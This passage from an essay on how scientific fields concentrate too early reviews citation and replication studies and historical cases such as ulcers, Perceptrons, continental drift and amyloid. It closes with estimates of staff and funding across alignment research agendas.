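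Larger fields replace their most-cited papers less often. In a subject with 1,000 new papers a year, the ranking of the 50 most-cited papers had a correlation of 0.25 with the next year's ranking, compared with 0.74 in a subject with 100,000. In the largest fields, the top 1% of papers kept their citations from year to year, while papers just below them lost about 17%.

Chu and Evans suggest two reasons. Readers with too much to read use famous papers to make sense of new ones, so authors tie their work to those famous papers. New ideas may also arrive so fast that none has time to spread before newer ones compete with it.

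The main confounder is age, since a field may settle on good foundations and then grow because of them. In a supplement to the paper, Chu and Evans compared each subject with itself and adjusted for calendar year. A tenfold increase in papers raised the correlation by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of aging did. A hundredfold increase would therefore add 0.18, just over a third of the 0.49 difference in the unadjusted figures.

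Rankings in small fields are also noisier. Suppose two papers attract 12 and 10 citations a year on average. By chance, the second will get more than the first in about 30% of years. If the averages are 1,200 and 1,000, this will almost never happen. So the leading papers would look more stable in a large field even if its researchers were just as open to new ideas. But noise doesn't explain why the top papers keep their citations while others lose them.

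A stable list of most-cited papers may also reflect agreement on tools rather than ideas. The same paper has been the most cited in molecular biology every year since 1982, and it describes a way to measure the amount of protein in a sample. Chu and Evans concede that it would be hard to call molecular biology stagnant.

The study also found that a smaller share of papers in large fields were "disruptive", meaning that later papers tend to cite them without citing their sources. In fields with 1,000 papers a year, about 49% of papers were more disruptive than not, compared with 13% in fields with 100,000. This isn't really independent evidence, because if everyone cites the same famous papers, people who cite a new paper will often cite its sources too.

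Later models cast some doubt on the explanation that a field's leading papers stay the same because researchers have too much to read. In the simulations of *Do "bad" citations have "good" effects?* (2023), each researcher could read only 120 papers. When the literature grew from 200 papers to 800, citations became more unequal, as Chu and Evans found, but turnover in citations rose by 26%.

*Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities* (Nunn, Horner and colleagues, 2026) shows that progress per person can fall as a field grows, even if its members readily accept new ideas. In one of its models, the researchers who know the most advance knowledge one step at a time, and everyone else spends their time catching up. The field's speed of progress is roughly √(2*N*/π) for *N* researchers. With 100 researchers, about 8% of their actions advance the field. With 10,000, the field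 moves ten times as fast, but only 0.8% of actions advance it. Slow progress relative to a field's size is therefore weak evidence that the field has settled on the wrong approach.

### How cautiously scientists choose problems

Andrey Rzhetsky and colleagues compared scientists' choices of what to study with more efficient ones in *Choosing Experiments to Accelerate Collective Discovery* (2015). They used millions of papers and patents to build a network of the chemical relationships that biomedical researchers had studied. The order in which links appeared let them infer how scientists made these choices. Scientists mostly added to knowledge of molecules that were already important, and their choices became more conservative over time.

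Rzhetsky and colleagues then simulated thousands of other strategies. The scientists' own strategy worked well for exploring the network early on and suited careers that require steady output. Once the network was mature, riskier strategies found new links much faster, and publishing failed experiments also helped.

The simulations measure efficiency by how quickly a strategy finds links, but some links are more valuable than others. Another fact about an important molecule may help more patients than a surprising fact about an obscure one. The simulated scientists also searched a network of relationships that real scientists had already published, so the simulations can't show what the whole field missed.

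Citations may also come too late to reward unusual choices. In *Opening Knowledge Gaps Drives Scientific Progress*, Kedrick, Yang and colleagues (2025) used 34 million papers from 1900 to 2020 to link scientific concepts when they first appeared together in a paper. A new link sometimes completes a ring of concepts, with connections across the ring that nobody has explored yet. For example, in 1994 Leonard Adleman used DNA molecules to solve a computing problem, which started the field of DNA computing.

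Only 0.84% of papers opened a gap like this. These papers received fewer citations in their first five years than other papers that linked concepts for the first time, but more over twenty years. A field that judges new approaches by their early citations would therefore tend to undervalue this kind of work.

The share of such papers has fallen since about 1930. Kedrick and colleagues point out that opening a gap gets harder once researchers have connected most of the concepts in a field, so the decline may not mean that scientists have become more timid.

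### Replication in centralized communities

Citations can't show whether the findings scientists agree on are true. *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results* (Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2019) compared 51,292 published claims about whether a particular drug increases or decreases the expression of a particular gene with independent results from a program in which robots had tested thousands of compounds on cells. A claim counted as replicated if the robots' results went in the same direction. Overall, 55.6% of the claims replicated, compared with about 50.3% expected by chance.

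About 93% of published findings supported the claimed direction, but only 41% of the effects were consistent across the robots' experimental conditions. Two papers on the same claim agreed 98.9% of the time when they shared an author and 88.9% of the time when they came from separate teams. Danchev and colleagues suspect that researchers tend not to publish results that contradict what they already believe.

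They then looked at 2,493 claims that had support from more than one paper and were consistent across the robots' conditions. They called a community centralized if a few scientists had contributed to many of the papers on a claim while most had contributed to only one. The odds of replication in the most centralized communities were 0.36 times those in the least centralized. If a claim had a 70% chance of replicating in the least centralized community, it would have about a 46% chance in the most centralized one. A claim supported by many papers from a centralized community was about as likely to replicate as one supported by a single paper.

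This fits the simulations by Jonard and colleagues, in which separate groups can correct one another only if they make different mistakes. But a claim may also attract many independent teams because it is true, since a strong, reliable effect is easier for outside laboratories to find and more attractive to study. Danchev and colleagues adjusted for how much each effect varied across the robots' experiments, which only partly addresses this problem.

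Centralized communities also tended to use similar methods and cite the same earlier work. The study therefore can't show whether a funder would help by bringing in new teams that use the same methods as the old ones.

### What happens after a star scientist dies

Cause and effect are easier to identify when a field loses a leader for reasons unrelated to its research. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active, at a median age of 61. They used topic similarity to identify 3,076 small subfields in which these scientists had worked, and compared them with 31,142 subfields whose eminent scientists were still alive.

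After a star scientist died, former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield, while other scientists published 8.6% more. The increase among non-collaborators was largest, at about 38%, for papers in the top 1% by long-run citations, and there was no increase in the bottom quarter. Most of the additional papers came from people who had done little or no work in the subfield before.

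The stars apparently had not used formal power to exclude outsiders. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 sat on grant review panels for the US National Institutes of Health, and another three edited journals. The increase was larger when the star had been especially eminent, and Azoulay and colleagues infer that outsiders were reluctant to challenge such a person. Outsiders also seemed less likely to enter subfields whose members worked on very similar topics or often collaborated, but those differences could be due to chance.

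This is better evidence of cause and effect than a comparison of large and small fields. Before the deaths, the stars' subfields followed the same trend as the others, and outsiders' contributions also rose after sudden deaths, which nobody could have prepared for.

It is less clear that the stars had been holding their subfields back. The newcomers brought in more recent ideas from elsewhere, but they mostly worked on the subfield's usual questions and didn't radically disrupt earlier work. They also didn't publish more papers in total, so they must have written fewer in other subfields. In a 2015 working paper, Azoulay and colleagues concluded that stars hold on to their position "a bit too long". The published version drops this conclusion and calls the implications for social welfare ambiguous. A leader who keeps newcomers out could help a young subfield build on shared assumptions, and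 the prospect of leading a subfield may persuade someone to take the risk of starting one.

### AI tools and the range of topics

Concentration can also come from a tool that many scientists adopt at once. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. They identified 310,957 that used AI, a category that ranged from older statistical methods to large language models.

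Hao and colleagues found that scientists who used AI published 3.02 times more papers, received 4.84 times more citations and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier than those who did not. More ambitious scientists may adopt new tools sooner, but the advantage in papers and citations remained among scientists whose careers had started similarly.

Hao and colleagues measured the range of topics by using a language model to turn each paper's title and abstract into a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects are close together. They drew samples of AI papers and of other papers, and measured the distance from the center of each sample to its farthest paper. The AI samples covered a 4.63% narrower range. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. The researchers think scientists use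 AI mostly on topics with plenty of data, and worry that this draws attention away from other questions.

Hao and colleagues compared AI papers with other papers and did not measure whether science as a whole had become narrower. AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total, and adding a narrow set of papers to a broad one doesn't reduce the range of the whole. Science becomes narrower only if scientists give up other topics to write those papers. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect. Most of their data also come from before large language models, so they give only an early indication of how today's AI affects science.

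Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that the AI tool AlphaFold 2 had the opposite effect. In July 2021, researchers suddenly gained access to hundreds of thousands of protein structures it had predicted. Basic research on proteins with no previously known structure then rose by 15 to 40% relative to research on proteins that already had one. Early drug development showed no such shift.

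The two results are compatible if scientists choose topics for which data are available. Most AI tools need a lot of existing data, so they favor well-studied topics, but AlphaFold provided data on proteins that researchers had neglected. An AI tool for alignment research could likewise narrow the field if it makes popular experiments easier to run, or broaden it if it makes neglected ones possible.

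*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) finds that papers that use AI tend to be more novel and to be cited more, especially when their authors adapt AI to the needs of their own field. But if hundreds of scientists apply the same new technique to similar problems, each paper may combine ideas in a new way while the papers together cover little ground. Rewarding individual papers for novelty therefore doesn't ensure that a field explores many approaches.

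### When concentration is premature

Citation records can't show whether a consensus was premature, because researchers may keep citing the same papers whether their field has found the best approach or is stuck on a poor one. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how well the abandoned approach would have done with more people working on it, and there is no record of work that was never done. Studies of citation records therefore seldom show that an abandoned approach was better.

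Danchev and colleagues come closest to solving this problem, because the robots ran their tests regardless of what scientists had agreed on. But the tests could cover only published claims. A better test of premature consensus would follow approaches that a field had dropped but that later received new funding for reasons unrelated to their promise, such as a lottery.

Alignment researchers publish far fewer than 100,000 papers a year, so the problems of centralized communities are more relevant to them than those of very large fields. They have no robots that can test thousands of their claims, but they could ask teams with different methods and no shared authors to check the findings that the most other work depends on.

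## Historical cases of early consensus

In a few historical cases, people eventually found out whether an approach their field had neglected was the better one. A wrong consensus isn't necessarily premature, since researchers may test every option as well as their tools allow and still be misled. To call a consensus premature, we need to know what researchers could have checked at the time but didn't.

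### Stomach ulcers and the study that got the blame

Zollman motivated his 2010 network model with the history of peptic ulcers, which are sores in the lining of the stomach or upper intestine. From the 1870s, doctors mainly explained them by either excess acid or bacteria. Several researchers saw spiral bacteria in the stomachs of people and animals before 1900. In 1954 the American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer examined stomach tissue from 1,180 people and found no such bacteria. He had used hematoxylin-eosin, a common stain that is unsuitable for detecting them. A silver stain would have worked much better. In Zollman's telling, Palmer's study was so convincing that nearly everyone dropped the bacterial hypothesis, and nobody investigated it seriously again until the late 1970s.

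By then doctors knew that reducing acid controlled ulcers but didn't cure them. In 1979 the Australian pathologist Robin Warren used a silver stain to see the bacteria now called *Helicobacter pylori* in a patient's stomach tissue. Most specialists did not believe Warren and his colleague Barry Marshall when they published their findings. Marshall drank a solution containing the bacteria, fell ill and took antibiotics to recover. Other laboratories then replicated their work, and Warren and Marshall won a Nobel Prize in 2005.

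Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, checked whether there was still any bacterial research for Palmer to stop. They searched the text of 162 English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from 1943 to 1953. Acid came up in 145 of them, while only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and only one of those discussed the idea in any detail. They also searched a large medical database for papers that mentioned both peptic ulcers and bacteria. If Palmer had ended an active line of research, the number of such papers should have fallen after his study, but they found 10 from the decade or so before it and 13 from the decade after.

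The bacterial hypothesis had other problems. Early bacteriologists had blamed the wrong microbes, and nobody could replicate their results. One of them, Edward Rosenow, thought infections in places such as the teeth and tonsils caused ulcers, and recommended removing the infected parts. From 1943, surgeons could treat ulcers fairly well by cutting the nerve that controls acid secretion. Ulcers became so common among soldiers in the Second World War that many doctors blamed stress.

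The text search covers only papers in English and starts in 1943, so it can't show when the bacterial hypothesis lost its supporters. Even if Palmer's study didn't cause the decline, it may have helped to prevent a revival. Antibiotics became widely available only in the 1940s, so the 1950s were the first good opportunity to test the hypothesis by treating patients. The Greek doctor John Lykoudis began doing this in 1958, apparently with great success, but he couldn't get his results published and the authorities eventually fined him.

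The consensus was premature in either case. In 1940, Freedberg and Barron had reported spiral bacteria in ulcer patients and stressed the importance of the silver stain. Palmer cited their paper. Anyone could have repeated his study with the silver stain, but nobody seems to have cared enough to do it.

But the case no longer shows that scientists agreed too early because they shared results too widely. Radomski and colleagues doubt that a replacement will be easy to find. When a mistaken result spreads, more people can criticize it, which usually leads to controversy rather than consensus. Zollman's simulation still shows that sharing results widely could cause premature agreement, but it has lost its best historical example.

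### The book that supposedly killed neural networks

AI researchers tell a similar story about the book *Perceptrons*. In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, a simple neural network that learns to classify inputs by adjusting numerical weights. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published the book, which contains proofs about what such networks cannot do.

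The best-known example is a unit that should output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. It multiplies the inputs by weights *w*₁ and *w*₂, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the total is above a threshold *t*. This leads to a contradiction:

- If both inputs are 0, the total is 0 and the output must be 0, so *t* cannot be negative.
- If only one input is 1, the output must be 1, so *w*₁ and *w*₂ must each be greater than *t*.
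- If both inputs are 1, the output must be 0, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ cannot be greater than *t*. But two numbers that are each greater than *t* add up to more than 2*t*, which is at least *t*.

A network with an extra layer of units between the inputs and the output can do this easily. Researchers knew that in the 1960s, but they had no good way to train the extra layer. Minsky and Papert wrote that they expected work on such networks to be "sterile", and according to the popular story, their prediction ended neural network research for more than a decade.

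The sociologist Mikel Olazaran interviewed many of the people involved and concluded in the 1990s that the decline had started before Minsky and Papert's book came out. Their arguments had already circulated for years. Several leading groups had also failed to train networks with more layers and were moving on to other problems. Meanwhile, the US Defense Department was putting much of its AI money into programs that reasoned with explicit symbols and rules. The book mostly gave researchers a respectable reason for a choice many had already made.

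Some researchers kept working on neural networks, including Stephen Grossberg in the United States, Teuvo Kohonen in Finland, and Shun'ichi Amari and Kunihiko Fukushima in Japan. In his 1974 doctoral thesis, Paul Werbos described the method now called backpropagation, which trains a network with several layers by working backward from its errors to find how much each weight contributed. Few people noticed, and the method became popular only after David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed in 1986 how well it worked.

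Minsky and Papert's theorems were correct, but they had no proof that networks with more layers would also fail. Researchers who treated that guess as a proven result were settling the question too early. It is much harder to say how much this slowed progress. The network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012 learned from 1.2 million labeled photographs, using fast graphics processors, and nobody had either in 1970. A larger field might have adopted backpropagation ten years sooner, but it could not have built that network. A few stubborn researchers in several countries were enough to continue the work until computers were powerful enough. This history fits Feyerabend's idea of keeping a stock of alternatives better than it fits the idea of dividing the field evenly.

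### Continental drift

Most geologists did not accept continental drift when it was first proposed. The American geologist Frank Taylor published a version of the theory in 1910, but most of his colleagues ignored it, according to NASA Earth Observatory's *Alfred Wegener (1880-1930)*. Two years later Wegener, a German meteorologist, made a much fuller case that the continents had once been joined. He cited similar fossils on continents now separated by oceans, signs of cold climates in places that are now warm, and matching rock formations on both sides of the Atlantic. Some geologists explained the fossils by land bridges that had since sunk. Wegener replied that bridges made of light continental rock could not have sunk into the denser ocean floor.

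Wegener suggested that forces from the Earth's rotation and the tides moved the continents, but the British geophysicist Harold Jeffreys calculated that they were far too weak. Du Toit, a South African geologist, kept collecting evidence for continental drift anyway and published *Our Wandering Continents* in 1937. Master's *The reception of “Our Wandering Continents” (1937)* reports that the geological establishment rejected the book severely, especially in North America, mainly because drift had no known mechanism. In 1949, the year after du Toit's death, his biographer wrote that the theory "probably has passed its zenith".

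In *Plate tectonics*, Oreskes (2011) disputes that geologists rejected continental drift because it lacked a mechanism. By the 1920s, the heat produced by radioactive rocks had cast doubt on the main theory of how mountains form, which was that the Earth is cooling and shrinking. Prominent geologists were complaining that they had no decent theory of mountain formation. By about 1930, the British geologist Arthur Holmes had also proposed a possible mechanism for drift, in which slow currents of hot rock beneath the crust carry the continents along.

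In *Robustness and The Rejection of Wegener's Continental Drift in the Thirties*, Fano and Macchia go further and argue that rejecting drift was not rational. They estimate that the climate evidence, the fossils and the matching rocks each had a probability of about 0.9 if drift was true and 0.1 if it was false. If the three kinds of evidence are independent, together they are 729 times as likely if drift is true as if it is false. Someone who began with only 1% confidence in drift should then have reached 88%, before considering any other evidence for or against it.

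This calculation has a hindsight problem, since Fano and Macchia already knew that drift was correct when they chose the figures. If each kind of evidence is only three times as likely under drift, the same person ends up 21% confident in drift. A geologist of the 1930s who took land bridges seriously as an explanation for the fossils could have chosen the lower figure for them in good faith.

The consensus broke when people could study the ocean floor. In the early 1960s, geologists proposed that new crust forms at mid-ocean ridges and spreads outward. As this crust cools, it records the direction of the Earth's magnetic field, which has reversed many times. Ships found matching magnetic stripes on the two sides of the ridges, as spreading would produce. By the end of the decade, most geologists had accepted plate tectonics, in which the continents ride on larger moving plates. Pellegrini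 (2019), in *Styles of Thought on the Continental Drift Debate*, is skeptical that irrefutable evidence settled everything. Still, most geologists changed their minds within a few years of getting this evidence, after ignoring du Toit's arguments for decades.

A geologist in 1935 could reasonably doubt that continents move and still think the theory worth pursuing. But many, particularly in North America, prematurely dismissed the few supporters of drift as cranks, which gave young geologists a strong reason not to look for a mechanism or for better measurements. It is less clear that du Toit's persistence sped up the discovery, since much of the decisive evidence came from sea-floor surveys undertaken for other reasons.

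### Alzheimer's disease and amyloid

The dispute over the cause of Alzheimer's disease is still going on, so nobody can judge it in hindsight yet. According to the amyloid hypothesis, which John Hardy and Gerald Higgins put in its standard form in 1992, the disease begins when a protein fragment called beta-amyloid builds up in the brain. There was good evidence for this, since families with rare inherited forms of Alzheimer's carry mutations that raise amyloid levels, and mice with such a mutated gene developed amyloid plaques and memory problems. But many old people die with plenty of plaques and no dementia, which was evidence against the hypothesis.

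APM Reports (2019) traces the concentration of Alzheimer's research money on one theory to a campaign in the 1970s by the founder of the US National Institute on Aging. Researchers with other ideas describe the field as hostile. Nearly half a dozen journals rejected Ruth Itzhaki's report of her 1991 discovery of a herpes virus in the brains of Alzheimer's patients before one accepted it. In an account published by the Good Science Project, a researcher who had reviewed grant applications for the Alzheimer's Association says that some supporters of the amyloid hypothesis wanted "to suffocate non-amyloid research".

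Rejected applicants in any field might say something similar, so it helps to count what people tested. *The highest clinical trial failure rate for any disease in modern medicine* (Guth, 2026) classifies 497 mid- and late-stage trials that ended between 2010 and 2026. The field tried many ideas, and only 31% of the trials targeted amyloid, but 11 of the 12 largest did. Ten of those 12 stopped because the drug wasn't working.

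Guth blames institutions more than biology: regulators who accepted amyloid removal as a sign of success, reviewers who had built careers on the theory, and companies that had already spent too much to stop. He points out that rival theories were in print before each of the 12 largest trials began, but this proves little, because rival theories are almost always in print. Drugs based on two of the rival theories he cites later failed in trials, as did nearly all other non-amyloid drugs. Spreading funding more evenly across theories would have exposed those failures sooner, but it might not have produced a treatment.

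Two antibodies that remove amyloid, lecanemab and donanemab, are now in use. In its main trial, lecanemab slowed decline by 27% over 18 months, a difference of 0.45 points on an 18-point scale. People disagree about whether patients would notice the difference. In April 2026, Cochrane's *Are medicines (anti-amyloid monoclonal antibodies) that reduce the build-up of abnormal proteins* combined 17 trials of such antibodies with 20,342 participants. The reviewers called the effect on cognition "trivial" and recommended that researchers turn to other mechanisms. They also found brain swelling in 119 of every 1,000 people who took the antibodies, compared with 12 of every 1,000 who took a placebo.

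Applied Clinical Trials' *Cochrane Review of Anti-Amyloid Alzheimer's Drug Trials Draws Sharp Criticism From Field* (2026) reports the main objection, that 15 of the 17 trials tested drugs doctors no longer use. Some of those drugs removed little amyloid, so their failure is poor evidence about the effect of removing it. That is a fair defense of the two approved drugs, though the psychiatrist Robert Howard noted that the benefits in individual trials were generally only about 2% of the range of the cognitive tests. Supporters of the amyloid hypothesis have also long made similar defenses. According to Guth, they explained each failed trial by its design, patients or timing, and did not reconsider the hypothesis.

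Timing may still be the right explanation. Brain changes begin 15 to 25 years before symptoms, and a 2025 study of people with inherited Alzheimer's found the first signs that early treatment might delay dementia. The TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 3 trial is still testing whether treatment before symptoms helps (Redacción Médica, *El alzhéimer cambia de paradigma y prepara el terreno para su tratamiento*, 2026). Yassine (2026) asks in *Have We Misunderstood Amyloid?* whether the field moved too quickly from the rare inherited forms to the common late-onset form, which may work differently.

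The most promising recent result comes from a drug against tau, another protein that accumulates in patients' brains. Volpe (2026), in *New Alzheimer's drug slows cognitive decline*, reports that people on one dose of diranersen declined 38% less over 96 weeks than those who started on a placebo, a difference of 1.09 points on the same 18-point scale. These are interim results from a mid-stage trial, and promising Alzheimer's drugs have often failed at the next stage. Even if this one succeeds, that won't refute the amyloid hypothesis, because the hypothesis treats tau damage as a later effect of amyloid.

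So the amyloid theory may be partly right, and the field may still have committed to it too early. Leading amyloid researchers disagreed about this in 2019. Paul Aisen rejected the idea that more openness would have brought faster progress, while Dennis Selkoe had "no doubt" that broader research would have. *Beyond the streetlight* (Cary, Wiley and colleagues, 2026) finds that trials still focus on well-understood biology and rarely test the targets that genetic data suggest.

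### AIDS, where quick agreement was right

Doctors first recognized AIDS in 1981. French researchers isolated the virus now called HIV in 1983, and within a few years most scientists agreed that it caused the disease. In 1987 Peter Duesberg, a distinguished virologist at Berkeley, argued that it did not, and he later blamed AIDS on recreational drugs and on the medicines doctors used against HIV.

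Like the dissenters who turned out to be right, Duesberg was an expert, complained that his views had cost him funding, and accused the field of agreeing too fast. Marshall's drink even had a counterpart in the 1990s, when Robert Willner, a Florida doctor who shared Duesberg's view, publicly pricked his finger with a needle carrying blood that he said came from a man with HIV.

In the case of AIDS, researchers tested the rival explanation that drug use, not HIV, caused the disease. In 1993 a Canadian team reported on gay men in Vancouver whom it had followed for years. Only men with HIV developed AIDS, although many of the uninfected men had used the same drugs. From 1996, combinations of medicines that suppress the virus kept patients alive, which would make no sense if the virus were harmless.

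In 2000 South Africa's president, Thabo Mbeki, appointed Duesberg and others who shared his view to an advisory panel, and the government delayed providing HIV medicines. Pride Chigwedere and colleagues at Harvard later estimated that the delay caused more than 330,000 deaths between 2000 and 2005. Most of the harm came from a government acting on the rejected theory, not from a few scientists pursuing it. But officials can act on public dissent that continues long after the test results are known, much as tobacco companies used honest research on asbestos.

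### The dissenters nobody remembers

Marshall and Wegener are famous because they were right. Suppose 100 researchers reject the consensus in their fields and five of them turn out to be right. If people remember all five but only two of the other 95, then 71% of the dissenters they remember were right, compared with 5% of all the dissenters. A young researcher who judges her own chances by the famous cases will badly overestimate them.

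Forgotten dissenters are easy to find in the same fields. Rosenow also defended a bacterial theory of ulcers, but he was wrong about which bacteria were responsible, where they lived and how to treat them. A few geologists who believed that continents had moved apart thought this had happened because the Earth was expanding. A clinical trial finally tested Itzhaki's herpes hypothesis, and in 2025 the investigators reported that an antiviral drug had not slowed patients' decline. She may have deserved a better hearing whether or not she was right.

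There is also a bias in the other direction, because people discover that a consensus was premature only if somebody returns to the rejected idea and makes it work. A good approach that nobody took up again would be missing from the record. Radomski and colleagues name only three prominent cases of hypotheses that scientists wrongly abandoned or ignored: ulcers, continental drift and Gregor Mendel's work on heredity. Such cases may be rare, or others may have gone unnoticed. Because of these opposing biases, famous cases can show how a field comes to agree too early, but not how often it happens.

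The claim that Palmer's paper stopped bacterial research goes back mainly to Warren and Marshall, and neural network researchers helped spread a similar story about *Perceptrons* after their field had recovered. In both cases, the side that eventually won blamed one publication for a decline that had started earlier and had several causes.

A fairer sample would start from old review articles, list every hypothesis that experts took seriously at the time, and trace what became of each. The ulcer literature gives some idea of the result. A historian whom Radomski and colleagues cite counts eight factors that doctors at some point considered important, including acid, germs, stress and an inborn "ulcer personality". A funder in 1950 who wanted to protect the neglected hypothesis that later led to a Nobel Prize would also have had to pay for several that failed.

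## How effort is spread across alignment agendas today

Nobody knows exactly how many alignment researchers there are or how many work on each agenda. The most detailed source is Arb Research's 2025 review, which sorts about 800 pieces of work from the previous twelve months into roughly 70 agendas and estimates the staff of most of them. The reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry. They explain in *Methodology* that they grouped work into one agenda if it had similar methods, similar aims or a common circle of researchers. They also say that they mostly captured work that people can already write papers about, so their list is least reliable for early, hard-to-explain ideas, which a field is most likely to drop too soon.

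### How many people work on each agenda

Adding up Arb Research's estimates for related agendas gives these totals:

| Group of agendas | Full-time staff |
|---|---|
| Iterative alignment | more than 500 |
| Interpretability (14 agendas) | about 380 to 930 |
| Evaluations and attacks on models to find flaws (12 agendas) | at least 360 |
| Using AI to supervise or explain AI (4 agendas) | 20 to 80 |
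| Guaranteed-safe AI | 10 to 100 |
| Theory (8 agendas) | 14 to 73 |
| Several AI systems, or AI in society (6 agendas) | 40 to 65 |
| AI control | 5 to 50 |

The totals count some people more than once because the same person can appear under several agendas. They also leave out agent foundations and debate, which have no estimates.

The ranges are too wide to be useful in Kitcher's formulas. With his simpler return function and *k* = 0.1, five people would bring control research to 39% of its ceiling, and 50 people would bring it to 99%. Even if everyone agreed on how much each extra person adds, we couldn't tell from these ranges whether control needs more people.

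Agendas differ greatly in size, and eighteen of them have at most ten people each. These include natural abstractions, the study of whether different minds arrive at the same concepts, and Scientist AI, a plan to build systems that predict and explain without pursuing goals. Ten people may be plenty for a mathematical theory, but an agenda that needs a large engineering team could be stuck below the critical mass in Kitcher's second model.

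Published work is concentrated in much the same areas. Interpretability and evaluations each account for about a quarter of the works that Arb Research lists under individual agendas, and theory accounts for about 8%. The reviewers chose works to illustrate each agenda, so the list probably makes small agendas look more productive than they are.

A separate count from September 2025 is much smaller, with 68 active organizations and about 620 full-time staff working on technical AI safety. About 20% of these staff are at organizations classed under interpretability and 16% at organizations classed under evaluations, while agent foundations has only eight people. This count is also rough, because it classes everyone listed under Anthropic as an interpretability researcher, includes one organization twice, and leaves out people who do safety research at places that don't call it that.

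The two sources differ mainly in how they count staff at the large AI companies. The smaller count includes 15 people at OpenAI and 30 at Google DeepMind, while Arb Research includes the teams that train models to behave as intended at most companies. If those teams are doing alignment research rather than ordinary product development, iterative alignment may be the largest agenda. Otherwise, interpretability and evaluations dominate a field of several hundred people.

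Both sources put growth at around 20% a year. At that rate, the total would have risen from 620 people to about 750 by autumn 2026.

### Who chooses the work

Arb Research estimates that in 2025 safety teams made up less than 5% of staff at Anthropic, less than 3% at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, less than 2% at Meta and less than 1% at xAI. But these companies are so large that even these small shares are a lot of people by the standards of alignment research.

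One company can also pursue many agendas. Anthropic had 13 safety-related teams, working on subjects as different as interpretability, control and the welfare of AI models. OpenAI had several teams but no public alignment agenda. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has said he very rarely gets to assign research, because researchers are "going to work on what they're going to work on". If so, researchers' own choices partly determine how effort is spread inside a company, as in Kitcher's model, although managers still decide whom to hire.

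Training programs may soon matter more than either. AI safety research fellowships expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish in 2026, several times the number of full-time staff in the smaller count. Many won't stay in the field, and those who do will need experienced mentors, who are scarce. Fellows will probably learn the agendas that already have senior people, so the programs could reproduce today's distribution of effort on a larger scale.

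Governments employ some researchers and give grants to others. The UK AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a pooled fund of more than £27 million. Its backers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, so it is not fully independent of the companies.

### Money from a few donors

Charitable funding is more concentrated than staff. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders, with estimates of what they gave in 2025 and expect to give in 2026:

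| Funder | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven others | about $32 million | about $138 million |

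Coefficient Giving's share of the listed total falls from 72% to 54%, so the field is becoming less dependent on one funder. These shares are approximate because some money passes between funders and gets counted twice. Coefficient Giving's $1 billion also covers catastrophic risks in general. Even the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave only 86% of its 2025 money to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), and much AI safety funding goes to policy or training instead of alignment research.

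Some of the funders in the table also share donors. Dustin Moskovitz, one of Coefficient Giving's two main donors, is providing $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is providing the rest. Both men also fund Lightcone Commons, a new grant program among the seven others. But different people choose the projects. The Survival and Flourishing Fund used twelve part-time recommenders in 2026, and Lightcone Commons has named fifteen evaluators. Having different evaluators helps unusual proposals find a sympathetic reader, but it gives little protection if a donor loses interest.

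A single grant can change the size of an agenda. Coefficient Giving is granting more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, which works on AI control. Per year, that is about as much as the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave to 88 projects combined in 2025.

Corrigibility research, which aims to build AI systems that accept correction and shutdown, has attracted much less money and work. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) finds 24 agendas that could help with the difficulty of specifying human values, but only six that could help with corrigibility. In its first round, a small fund for corrigibility research awarded $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants. People evidently want to do this work, though the figures don't show how many of the rejected proposals were good.

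Reliable figures for how the large funders divide their money among agendas are hard to find. Longterm Wiki's *All Source Checks* (2026) cites an analysis of $28 million in technical safety grants that Open Philanthropy made in 2024, which found that 68% went to evaluations and benchmarks. Open Philanthropy later invited proposals for $40 million of work in 21 research areas, so it may have broadened its portfolio since.

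### Different meanings of alignment

The three aims that Jha and colleagues distinguish also explain some of the disagreement over headcounts. The phrase "AI alignment" became established around 2016 among people worried about very capable future systems. Other researchers then adopted it for getting today's models to do what users ask. Each aim applies to something different:

- Doing the intended task is a matter of behavior that developers can measure now.
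- Avoiding harm to society depends on how people use a system, so a model can work exactly as designed and still be misaligned.
- Preventing an AI takeover depends on what a future system would try to bring about, which researchers can't observe directly.

The training teams at AI companies clearly work on alignment in the first sense, but someone using the third sense could reasonably leave most of them out.

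People with different aims also tend to work separately. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) studied the divide between AI safety and AI ethics, which focuses on present harms such as biased decisions. They used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 published at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They then examined who had written papers together rather than counting citations, which are a noisy sign of whether researchers engage with each other's work.

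Among authors with at least two of these papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics. If authors chose partners at random from the two groups, the figure would be about 51%. 5% of the papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the groups. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 200 best-connected authors, collaborations between the groups fell from 16.9% to 10.3% of the total.

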